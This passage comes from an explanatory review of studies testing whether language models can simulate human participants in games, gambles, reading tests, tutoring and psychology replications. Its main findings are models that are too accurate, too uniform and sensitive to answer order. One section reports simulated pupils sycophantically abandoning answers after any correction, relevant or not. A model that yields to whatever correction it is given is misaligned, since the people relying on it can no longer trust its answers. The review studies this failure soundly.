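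In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 9 with those of 20 other scripts. Accuracy fell by roughly 66 to 87 percent on average, depending on the model. On a separate test, the models correctly converted between 77 and 92 percent of the numbers into standard digits, but many of them did not apply that ability when asked for a sum or a product. Listing the matching digits in the prompt helped most.

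The second experiment changed only the punctuation of the numbers. A number written 922,436.38 in the United States is written 922.436,38 in much of Europe and Latin America and 9,22,436.38 in India. When Reddy and colleagues accepted answers in any format, most models did fairly well, although they were generally less accurate than with American punctuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with all the formatted numbers, perhaps partly because it was the only model examined that splits every number into single digits before processing it.

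Accuracy dropped further when the answer had to be in the same format as the question, and was lowest when the comma and the period were swapped. Naming the separators in the prompt barely helped, but two solved examples raised accuracy by 20 to 60 percent. This suggests that in many of the failures, the models could do the calculation but wrote the answer incorrectly.

That is still a problem for a synthetic study, which has only the written answers. Suppose a researcher simulates Americans and Germans, gives each group a numeracy question with local punctuation, and scores the replies by exact match. The simulated Germans might do worse, and the researcher might report a national difference in numeracy, even though real Germans grew up with the decimal comma and would have no trouble with it.

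Format can therefore also hide hyper-accuracy. If unfamiliar punctuation happened to lower a model's score to the human average, the match would not be evidence about human reasoning, and it would disappear if the punctuation changed.

### The 11–20 money request game

Strategic games add another difficulty, because a good answer depends on what other people will do. In the 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each player gets the amount they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a 20-shekel bonus.

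Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels and requires no thought about the other player. Economists call this level 0. A level-1 player expects the other to ask for 20, so she asks for 19 and, if she is right, gets 39 with the 20-shekel bonus. A level-2 player expects the other to ask for 19, so she asks for 18 and, if she is right, gets 38. Each further step gives up one more shekel for a chance at the bonus, so the request is a rough measure of how many steps ahead a player has thought.

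No single number can be best for everyone: if all players asked for 17, for example, any one of them could earn more by asking for 16. In the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, players therefore choose at random, with probabilities that make every number they use earn 20 shekels on average. Asking for 19 earns 19 shekels, plus 20 more if the other player asks for 20, so the probability of asking for 20 must be 5 percent. The same reasoning gives 10 percent for 19, 15 percent for 18, 20 percent for 17 and 25 percent for 16, and the remaining 25 percent goes to 15.

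Arad and Rubinstein's 108 human players typically asked for 17, or level 3. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested eight models on the game, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama, with 1,000 separate sessions for each model. The more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20. They were less strategic than people and far from the equilibrium, in which players ask for 19 or 20 only 15 percent of the time.

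GPT-3.5 was the exception, with requests that covered the whole range and varied more than people's did. So the models departed from the human distribution in different ways, and the larger models were not consistently closer to it.

Gao and colleagues also asked the models to explain their choices. Claude 3 Opus cited fairness as a reason for large requests, which leave the other player a chance at the bonus. Both Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes got the rule backward and wrote that asking for one shekel more would earn the bonus. Such explanations are only weak evidence of why a model made a choice. For example, GPT-4 attributed its request for 19 to loss aversion, but its answers did not change in a version of the game where every request below 20 had the same cost.

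Another version adds a rule that a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. With this rule, people chose 19 more often and thought fewer steps ahead overall. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered as before, while GPT-3.5 moved toward 12. An experimenter relying on GPT-4 would have wrongly concluded that the rule doesn't affect people's choices.

The researchers then tried to make the models more human.

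- **Reasoning instructions:** Telling a model to think step by step, to take a deep breath or that the task was important had very little effect on the largest models. Some smaller models changed their answers, but not toward the human pattern.
- **Roles and languages:** Calling the model a "human" or a "rational" player changed some models' answers, and so did translating the rules. GPT-4 thought fewer steps ahead in Chinese than in English.
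- **Personas:** The researchers collected answers from 143 Americans, along with their age, income, religion and other characteristics. Giving these characteristics to the models did not make their answers more varied or more human.
- **Examples:** When the prompt contained three sample answers, the models mostly stayed close to them. Samples of 18, 19 and 20 led to high requests, and samples of 11, 12 and 13 led to low ones.
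- **The original article:** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern when they could look up Arad and Rubinstein's paper, but their answers still differed significantly from people's.

Only fine-tuning (further training on examples) produced a distribution that the researchers could not distinguish statistically from the human one. They trained GPT-4o on 108 answers that matched the original results, then compared its answers with those same results. This shows that GPT-4o can learn the distribution, but not that it could predict how people would play a new game. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on a large collection of human choices, is a better test of that. Its requests were varied, but they did not match people's either.

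### Guessing a fraction of the average

In another game, the models were more strategic than people. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. With two-thirds, a player who expects the others to pick at random, averaging about 50, would pick 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 would pick 22, and so on. If all players carry this reasoning to its end, they all pick 0, the Nash equilibrium.

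Economists call this a beauty contest. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* traces the name to John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) gave five models 16 versions of the game from earlier human experiments and collected 50 answers from each model for each version. The prompt described the other players and told the model that it belonged to the same group, with the same skills, knowledge, intelligence and education. The table gives the average guess in five of the versions.

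| Target and players | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of average, 18 students | 27.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 2/3 of average, 18 students | 36.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| 2/3 of average, 2 students | 35.6 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| 2/3 of average, 2 people at economics or psychology conferences | 21.7 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
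| 2/3 of average, 18 people at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models guessed lower than people in almost every comparison. The only clear exceptions are the two GPT models in the last row, where the human players were experts. The guesses also differed greatly between models. Llama's average of 2.0 in the first row looks like that of a group of game theorists, while GPT-4o's 20.4 is much closer to the students' 27.1.

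The averages don't really support HSE University's description of the models as playing "too smart" and often losing as a result. In the first row, the target, half of the human average, is 13.5. Claude's average guess was less than one point away, and all five models were closer than the average student. In the second row, where the target is 24.5, only Llama was further away than the average student. The models also never played against anyone, so there were no wins or losses to count. A low guess can be good play against real students even if it poorly represents how they play.

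In the two-player version, where the target is two-thirds of the average, the lower number always wins because the target is always below the midpoint between the two guesses. Choosing 0 can therefore never lose, whoever the opponent is, which makes it a weakly dominant strategy. Yet each of the five models guessed between 18 and 26 on average when the opponent was a student. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* that none of the models' explanations correctly identified the dominant strategy.

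People also often fail to choose 0. In the original experiment, only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of conference participants did. The models shared this failure but did not reproduce the human answers, since their guesses were 10 to 17 points below the students' average.

The descriptions of the players did affect the guesses. When the target was half the average, Gemini's average guess was 0.1 in a group with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and 16.6 in a group with low scores. People with high scores also choose lower numbers, but Alekseenko and colleagues compared the models only with the direction of the human result, so they could not check the size of the difference.

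Model size also affected the guesses. Dolan describes a comparison of Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The smallest often guessed as high as people or higher, while the largest guessed much closer to 0. A researcher who switches to a larger model for better quality could therefore get data that is less like human responses.

Gao and colleagues suggest that memorization explains why models thought too few steps ahead in the 11–20 game and too many in the beauty contest. They asked their models to write out the instructions for both games, 100 times each. Accuracy was 75 to 100 percent for the beauty contest and close to zero for the 11–20 game. The beauty contest is a standard textbook example, with a solution of 0.

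This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and prompts, so the familiarity of the game is not the only difference. Either way, researchers cannot correct for excess rationality by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's answers, because the error may go in the opposite direction in a less familiar game.

### Choosing between gambles

Unlike the bat-and-ball problem, a choice between $5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $12 has no correct answer. The gamble has a higher expected value (the payoff multiplied by its probability) of $6, but someone who takes the $5 may simply prefer certainty. Hyper-accuracy in the strict sense therefore cannot occur, but a related distortion can occur if the model treats the option with the higher expected value as correct.

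Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles from a large collection of human data. At least 15 people had faced each choice. The researchers asked models to predict what a person would choose, either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. They then measured how strongly the predictions correlated with expected value and with people's actual choices. In the table, 1 is a perfect correlation.

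| | Expected value, direct | Expected value, with reasoning | People's choices, direct | People's choices, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at 0.48. When GPT-4o was prompted to reason, its predictions correlated with expected value at 0.94, as if people almost always took the better bet. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the models' predictions followed expected value less closely than people's choices did. An analysis of GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers suggests that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

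All four correlations with the human percentages are higher with reasoning (last column) than in the column before. Correlation mainly measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the human percentages, though, and the average squared difference between the predicted and real percentages also grew, from 0.137 to 0.160 for GPT-4 Turbo and by some amount for both Llama models. This is probably because the answers stopped varying. In a trial on 1,000 problems, repeated runs with reasoning always gave the same answer. A model that always picks the same gamble predicts that 100% of people will pick it, even when people split 60 to 40.

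Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered similarly whether it was predicting someone else's choice, which is a question about beliefs, or making the choice itself, which is a question about preferences. After reasoning, its answers correlated with expected value at 0.94 when it predicted someone else's choice and 0.90 when it made the choice itself. Adding demographic profiles did not change the overall result. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

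Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be partly responsible, because editing removes many mistakes from books and articles. They also ran the task in reverse, asking models to infer a person's preferences from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with those of human participants at 0.97. People, too, tend to interpret others' behavior as more rational than it is. This makes the distortion hard to notice, because a researcher may think overly rational answers look human.

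## Reading tests answered by simulated schoolchildren

When a model is too accurate to stand in for a person, researchers can instruct it to answer like someone with less knowledge. Aher and colleagues' story about a five-year-old who calculates the travel time to the moon suggests that this can fail, but a single story doesn't show how badly. A reading test can measure this because the pupil and the model get the same text, the text contains the answers, and researchers can compare the model's score with those of real children.

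Balog and Bakken used such a test in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, where GPT-5.4 far outscored the pupils it was simulating. Their data come from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions about 156 texts. In a 45-minute session, pupils repeatedly chose one of two texts and answered questions about it. Most questions (668) required them to find information in the text, and the rest required them to connect several parts of it or judge it critically. Nearly all the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, but 44 had checkboxes, and pupils got credit only if they ticked exactly the right ones.

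The researchers simulated 1,198 of the pupils, giving each simulated pupil the same questions as a real one. They kept the other 1,161 pupils as a benchmark for how much two groups of real children differ. In the persona prompt, they told the model to answer as a typical 10-to-11-year-old in Norway would, and added that the student may not always answer correctly.

The table shows the share of correct answers and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap) between the simulated and real pupils' individual scores.

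| | Average score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,198 real pupils | 0.687 | – |
| The other 1,161 real pupils | 0.661 | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 | 0.518 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.956 | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.958 | 0.646 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.966 | 0.679 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.972 | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.974 | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.985 | 0.773 |

Every model answered almost everything correctly, despite the reminder that the pupil might answer incorrectly. Balog and Bakken retested two of the models with the whole prompt in Norwegian, which made little difference.

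### Why random guessing fitted better

Random guessing missed the pupils' average by 0.309, more than any of the models did. But it came closer on the divergence, because that measure depends on how much the two sets of scores overlap. Real pupils' scores vary widely, and guessers' scores vary enough that the luckier guessers score about as well as the weaker pupils. The models' scores cluster tightly near 1, a level few real pupils reach.

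A rough calculation shows why the stronger models fitted worse. Each pupil answered about 30 questions, so if every simulated pupil has the same probability p of getting a question right, the standard deviation of their scores is the square root of p(1 − p)/30. That is 0.037 for Mixtral and only 0.022 for Gemini-3.7-Flash. As a model approaches a perfect score, its average moves further from the children's, and the already small spread of its scores shrinks.

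The same formula gives a spread of 0.085 for a simulated class with the right average of 0.687. That would probably still be too narrow, because the simulated pupils all share one persona, while the real pupils came from three grades and differed in ability. Some of the missing spread therefore comes from the study's design and not from the models' knowledge.

Random guessing also predicted which questions were hard better than the models did. The share of guessers who got a question right correlated at 0.41 with the share of pupils who did, compared with 0.24 to 0.33 for the models. The response format probably explains this. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but rarely ticks exactly the right checkboxes, and the pupils also found the checkbox questions hardest.

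### Limiting what the model can remember

Balog and Bakken's remedy takes information away from the model instead of asking it to pretend. It borrows from research on working memory, the small store of information that a person can keep in mind at once. Adults can hold about four items, and children of this age hold four or fewer. The simulation has three steps:

1. The model receives the text and writes down at most four facts from it, without answering any questions.
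2. The program removes the text.
3. The model receives a question and answers it from those facts alone.

Balog and Bakken call this version single-pass reading, because it resembles a pupil reading the text once and never looking back. In a second version, targeted scanning, the model receives the question with the text and writes down at most two relevant facts, like a pupil who searches the text for each answer. If a question depends on three facts, the model has to answer without at least one of them.

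The next table shows the results for two of the six models. The last column is the correlation between real and simulated pupils in how often they got each question right.

| | Gap in average score | Divergence | Correlation by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other real pupils | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4, persona prompt only | 0.287 | 0.732 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, single-pass reading | 0.129 | 0.188 | 0.22 |
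| GPT-5.4, targeted scanning | 0.271 | 0.618 | 0.40 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, persona prompt only | 0.285 | 0.713 | 0.29 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, single-pass reading | 0.031 | 0.086 | 0.30 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, targeted scanning | 0.238 | 0.470 | 0.45 |

Single-pass reading narrowed the gap in average score for all six models, from 0.27–0.30 to 0.03–0.13. The best model's remaining gap was about the same as the difference between the two groups of real pupils. But even the lowest divergence, 0.086, was 14 times the divergence between those groups. Targeted scanning changed the average much less, probably because two well-chosen facts often contain the answer. It was better at identifying which questions were hard, but the best correlation was only about half that between the two groups of pupils.

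Balog and Bakken also tried the much cruder method of changing correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average score matched the pupils'. For Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, this reduced the divergence to 0.093, almost as low as with single-pass reading. So most of the improvement in the distribution of scores comes from making more mistakes. Single-pass reading was better at reproducing which questions the pupils found hard. The correlation between the real and simulated difficulty rankings was 0.30 with single-pass reading and 0.09 with random changes.

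The memory limit is also more practical than the random changes, which require the researcher to know the pupils' average in advance. The limit of four comes from psychology and needs no test results. But it imitates only how much a child remembers. The model still picks out important facts, records them accurately and can use its general knowledge to rule out wrong options. Choosing the facts well mattered little, as the results were about the same when the researchers had a model write down 12 facts and kept four at random.

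### Telling a model how weak to be

The original prompt did not say how often the pupil makes mistakes, so Balog and Bakken tried another that described a below-average reader who answers only about two out of three questions correctly. The new prompt had almost no effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose gap in average score went from 0.279 to 0.277. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's gap fell from 0.285 to 0.073. An instruction can therefore lower a model's score, but this one includes the number that a researcher would usually want the simulation to predict.

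Models also reacted very differently to instructions in an American study. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests pupils across the United States. They used the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, to place the language models on the same scale as the pupils. The formula gives a test-taker with ability θ the following probability of answering a question of difficulty b correctly:

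P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

The probability of a correct answer is 50 percent when a pupil's ability equals the question's difficulty, and 73 percent when ability is one unit higher. The average pupil has an ability of 0, which is the 50th percentile.

Without a persona, most models scored far above the average fourth-grader in reading. When prompted to act as an average fourth-grader, o3-mini stayed above the 99th percentile, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from the 99.7th to the 62nd, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th to the 5th. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil in every grade and both subjects.

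By contrast, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found that telling 21 models to answer as weak, average or strong students had almost no effect, typically changing accuracy by less than one percentage point. On a reading test for learners of English, GPT-5 got 95.8 percent right with no role, 95.7 percent as a weak student and 96.1 percent as a strong one. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge, a term for people's difficulty in ignoring what they know when they think about someone who knows less.

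The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues deliberately said little in their prompts about what a weak student is like. In their most detailed prompt, Srivatsa and colleagues told the model to consider first whether an average pupil would get the question right and, if not, to give the most likely wrong answer. That prompt changed scores the most, but it did not always bring them closer to the pupils' scores.

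For some purposes, ranking the questions by difficulty matters more than getting the score right. Test developers, for example, want to know which new questions will be hardest. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated classes with four levels of ability and gave them 631 NAEP mathematics questions. The share of simulated pupils who got each question right correlated with the real share at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. As with the choices between gambles, a high correlation doesn't mean that the overall scores are accurate.

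Acquaye and colleagues got the best predictions from models that were relatively weak at mathematics. In grade 4, Gemma 2 9B, which could solve 72 percent of all the questions itself, reached a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.42 for Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve 81 percent. But Qwen2.5 32B could solve 93 percent and still reached 0.60, so weakness at mathematics doesn't fully explain the results.

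### Hiding a single fact

Keeping one fact secret should be easier for a model than reading like a child. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested this easier task with short scenes in which a model plays a character who cannot hear or understand something another character says. The prompt includes the words and a note that the character has no access to them. Zhang measured how often the character reveals the hidden fact and, to correct for lucky guesses, subtracted how often it names the fact from an otherwise identical scene.

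Eleven downloadable models revealed speech their character had not heard 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, though most of them correctly answered a separate question about what the character had heard. Five of six commercial models rarely revealed any, and the rate for GPT-6 Sol was at most 1 point. So some recent models can follow an instruction not to use a fact, at least when the character only has to stay silent about it. A simulated pupil must also produce a believable wrong answer.

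Even this ability depended on format. In one setup, Gemma-4-31B revealed no unheard speech, but changing only the layout of the scene information raised its rate to 62 points. When Zhang combined several such changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 0 to 21 points.

Replacing the hidden material with what the character could observe stopped the leaks completely. This is the same idea as Balog and Bakken's memory limit and has the same weakness, because a program can remove a text from the prompt but not a fact or skill that the model learned in training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes a second model for such cases. It would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact or method, and let the first model use that knowledge with that probability. This would require good estimates, but Li and colleagues found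 that models are poor at judging what people find difficult.

### The right number of errors and the right kind

A simulated class can make as many mistakes as a real one without making the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose a third-grader always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. For 325 − 74, he gets 351 instead of 251, because he takes 2 from 7 in the middle column. A teacher can work out what he has misunderstood from that answer. A simulated pupil who makes random mistakes might answer 248, which doesn't point to any particular misunderstanding. Balog and Bakken recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, so their results can't show whether the simulated pupils made the same kinds of mistakes as real children.

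Raphael is a simulated third-grader in a program for training teachers. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines 130 conversations between teachers and Raphael or two other simulated pupils. Each pupil has a profile that lists what the pupil knows and misunderstands. In one conversation, a teacher asked how many apples would remain if she took 30 from 325. Raphael's mistaken method gives 315, but the model correctly answered 295. Xu and colleagues call such lapses competence leakage.

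In the subtraction exercise, 67 percent of the departures from the profile involved knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had. The figure was 55 percent in a science exercise and 37 percent in an addition exercise for first-graders. The researchers chose only conversations that contained at least one departure, so these figures don't measure how often simulated pupils depart from their profiles.

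Xu and colleagues then recreated situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had leaked knowledge. In the subtraction exercise, the model leaked again in 62 percent of trials when it received only the teacher's question, and in 90 percent when its instructions also included the earlier conversation. Testing simulated pupils with single questions can therefore make them look more reliable than they are. More capable models generally leaked less, but giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason did not reduce leaks in conversations.

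In the reading test, by contrast, more capable models were worse at simulating pupils, possibly because of the instructions. Raphael's profile spells out a wrong method that a capable model can follow step by step, while the Norwegian prompt said only that the pupil might make mistakes.

A simulated pupil also has to give up a mistake for the right reason. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) told models that they were pupils who had given a certain wrong answer, such as 63 instead of 57 for 182 − 125. Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer in 91 percent of cases when the teacher explained the actual misunderstanding, 89 percent when the teacher explained a different one, and 73 percent when the teacher said only that the answer was wrong.

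Do and colleagues subtract the average of the last two rates from the first, which gives a score of 0.10 here. A pupil who always changed his answer after the relevant explanation, and never otherwise, would score 1. All seven models scored close to 0 under ordinary prompts, but those prompts did not describe the misunderstanding, so the models had to infer what the pupil believed. Training on examples of selective correction raised the score by up to 0.56.

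Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the underlying problem the competence paradox, in which a model trained to be broadly capable has to play someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method, so its mistakes tend to look like an expert's small slips. A good simulated Raphael would make his mistake wherever it applies, keep making it through a long conversation, and still solve the problems he should be able to solve. Yuan and colleagues therefore want researchers to state exactly what a simulated learner knows, what causes its errors and how its knowledge changes.

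Even if a model cannot unknow anything, researchers only need its simulated people to seem not to know, because a study records only what they say or do. GPT-6 Sol's characters almost never used the hidden facts, although these were still in the model's prompt. The characters must also avoid using such facts when the question or the format changes.

Test writers can base each wrong option on a specific misunderstanding, so that a student's choice shows what kind of error they made. Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gives the example of a program that checks whether a list contains anything before reading its first item. A beginner who thinks the computer always carries out both steps will expect an error when the list is empty. Models can predict to some extent which wrong options tempt people. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), the best model picked the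 most popular of three wrong options 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

### Training on real pupils' answers

Researchers can train a model on mistakes that people have made instead of describing mistakes to it. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 60 individual learners of chess, English writing and mathematics. They first trained one model per subject on the pooled records of many learners, so that it picked up common mistakes. They then trained a separate copy on each learner's own records.

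The chess simulators chose the player's actual move in 51 percent of positions, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.4 with a persona prompt. Maia2, a program that predicts the moves of players at a given skill level, reached 45 percent, so much of the advantage over prompting seems to come from training on human games, and less from modeling a particular player.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator switched to the recommended move after advice from a tutor. Their simulators switched 91 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for GPT-5.4. This measure counts every such switch as a success, so it cannot distinguish a pupil who has understood the advice from one who gives in to any correction, as the models did in Do and colleagues' test.

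Training also requires the human data that many researchers hope to do without. The chess simulators learned from 100,000 pooled records and another 1,000 from each player. Such records exist for popular games and long-running school platforms, but not for experiments that nobody has run yet.

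## Many Labs 2: uniform answers and reversed answer options

Psychology experiments often ask for judgments and preferences rather than facts, such as whether a kiss from a movie star is worth more than $50. A model can't be too accurate on such a question, but it can still give the same answer in every run, as if recalling a fact, and that answer can change completely when the order of the options is reversed. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, found both problems in one set of experiments.

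They took their material from Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 published findings with much larger samples. *Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) reports on 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, about half of whom took part in each study. Only 15 of the 28 replications gave a significant effect in the original direction, and the median effect size fell from d = 0.60 to 0.15. These failures make the project a good test for a language model, because a model that has merely learned the published literature should reproduce findings that did not replicate in people.

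### Fourteen studies with GPT-3.5

Park and colleagues left out 14 of the 28 studies because they used pictures, compared countries, depended on handwriting or fonts, or could not be turned into plain text for some other reason. They ran each of the other 14 about 1,000 times on text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model from the crowd experiment, at temperature 1. They preregistered their analysis plan.

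Park and colleagues instructed the model to replace a blank with a single capital letter, even where the letters stood for points on a seven-point scale. They followed the question with a checklist for confirming that the reply was exactly one letter long. The prompts contained no personas, so two runs in the same condition could differ only through random sampling. They had assumed that a temperature of 1 would produce enough variation.

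In six of the 14 studies, GPT-3.5's answers were too uniform for the planned analysis. In the other eight, it reproduced three of the original findings. It also matched three of the Many Labs 2 results, though not the same three. The human replications confirmed four of the eight original findings, one more than GPT-3.5 did. The table gives Cohen's d for five of the eight studies, with a minus sign for an effect in the opposite direction to the original.

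| Finding | Original study | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about an orderly world makes people keener to pursue goals | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| People overestimate how many others would choose as they do (traffic ticket) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Students expect to be called on when they have not prepared | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 |
| A costly scarf seems more generous than a cheap coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 |
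| An extreme parent is both chosen and rejected more often | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 |

The results in the first two rows look similar to the human ones. The third row shows a large effect in the wrong direction. Simulated students who had prepared for class rated their chance of being called on much higher than those who had not. One of the studies missing from the table asked about satisfaction with a relationship and with life as a whole. In people, the two answers have correlations of about 0.4, but in GPT-3.5 the correlation was between −0.4 and −0.5.

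The last row counts as a successful replication of the original study. Participants decide a custody case between an average parent and one with strong good and bad points. Half are asked which parent to award custody to, and half which parent to deny it to. GPT-3.5 awarded custody to the extreme parent in 96 percent of runs and denied it to the same parent in 100 percent. But a model that always picked the same letter, whatever the question, would produce almost exactly this result. Park and colleagues did not reverse the options in this study, so the data cannot rule out that explanation.

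### What counts as a "correct answer"

Park and colleagues called the uniformity in the other six studies the "correct answer" effect, because the runs resemble replies to a question with one right answer. They applied the term when at least 99 percent of runs gave the same answer to a question central to the study, and they call this threshold arbitrary.

One of the six studies asks people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. Half the participants would get their choice for certain, and half would have a 1 percent chance of getting it. In the original study, with 20 people per group, most chose the cash when it was certain and the kiss when the chance was 1 percent. In Many Labs 2, about half chose the kiss either way. GPT-3.5 chose the kiss in all 1,040 runs.

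Uniform answers can make a statistic impossible to calculate even when the model's results go in the same direction as people's. In the trolley study, participants judge two ways of saving five people at the cost of one life. In Many Labs 2, 71 percent of people judged it permissible to divert a runaway trolley toward one person, and 17 percent judged it permissible to push a large man in front of it. GPT-3.5 judged the first permissible in 36 percent of runs and the second in none. The planned analysis used an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a "permissible" answer in the first case by the odds in the second. The ratio was 11.5 for people but could not be calculated for GPT-3.5, because its odds in the second case were zero.

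In another of the six, GPT-3.5 may have been too consistent. Shoppers can save $5 by driving 20 minutes to another store. People are more willing to go when the saving is on a $15 item than when it is on a $125 item, although the $5 is worth the same. GPT-3.5 chose to go in every run in both conditions. The drive isn't necessarily worth $5, but an economist would call it rational to treat the two savings alike. The result resembles the models' overly rational choices between gambles, and it removes the bias that the experiment was designed to show.

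### Reversing the options

Park and colleagues then repeated the six studies with the answer options in reverse order. Some studies had more than one uniform answer, so there were nine to test. Park and colleagues called an answer robust if at least 90 percent of runs still gave it, and six of the nine met that threshold.

| Answer | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5, original order | GPT-3.5, reversed order |
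|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a certain kiss to certain cash | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers a 1% chance of the kiss | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Pushing the man is impermissible | 83% | 100% | over 99% |
| Would let a supermarket use video of them in an advertisement | 54% | over 99% | 92% |
| Would travel to save on the cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Would travel to save on the expensive item | 32% | 100% | over 99% |
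| Chairman deserves the most blame for a harmful side effect | 49% | 100% | 94% |
| Chairman deserves the most praise for a helpful side effect | under 3% | over 99% | 4% |
| Describes self as conservative | 23% | over 99% | 0% |

The number of robust answers depends on the cutoff. Two of the six, on the advertisement and the chairman's blame, fell below 99 percent when the options were reversed, so only four of the nine answers would have passed if Park and colleagues had required 99 percent in both orders.

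When the answer stays the same after the options are reversed, as with the certain kiss, the model has a stable default based on the option's content rather than its position. That default can still differ from human answers. About half of the people in Many Labs 2 chose the cash, but no run did. Testing both orders would falsely reassure a researcher here, because only human data can show that the model's preference is far too uniform.

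By contrast, reversing the options changed the answer to the political question. With seven options running from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative", 99.6 percent of runs chose "strongly conservative". With the list reversed, 99.3 percent chose "strongly liberal". The model was picking the last option regardless of its content, so its answers contained no information about politics, and "correct answer" is a misleading name for this result.

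The model's other answers support this reading. After the political question, respondents rate how much various considerations matter in deciding right and wrong, on a scale from 0 to 5. Human conservatives gave moral purity an average of 2.88 and human liberals gave it 1.44, while simulated conservatives gave it 3.07 and simulated liberals 2.88. The political label therefore had only a small effect, presumably because a text predictor tends to stay consistent with the text it is continuing. Park and colleagues conclude that both simulated groups leaned to the right. They also point out that the model rated all five kinds of moral concern highly, including those that matter most to liberals, so the lean may reflect a tendency to agree more than it reflects politics.

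Showing each order to half of the participants, the usual way to deal with order effects, would not have fixed this survey. Pooling the two sets of runs gives a sample of about 50 percent strong conservatives, 50 percent strong liberals and almost no moderates, whereas 39 percent of the people in Many Labs 2 were moderates. The average would look balanced, but a researcher might report extreme polarization.

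The result for the 1 percent chance of a kiss lies between these cases. The figure would have stayed at 100 percent if GPT-3.5 had always preferred the kiss, and dropped to 0 if it had always chosen the first option. It was 54 percent, so both preferences seem to have contributed. Park and colleagues suggest that the model favored the first of two options and the last of seven. That fits the answers that changed, but the model still assigned the chairman maximum blame in 94 percent of runs after that option moved from last place to first. Position may determine the answer mainly when the model has no strong preference about the content.

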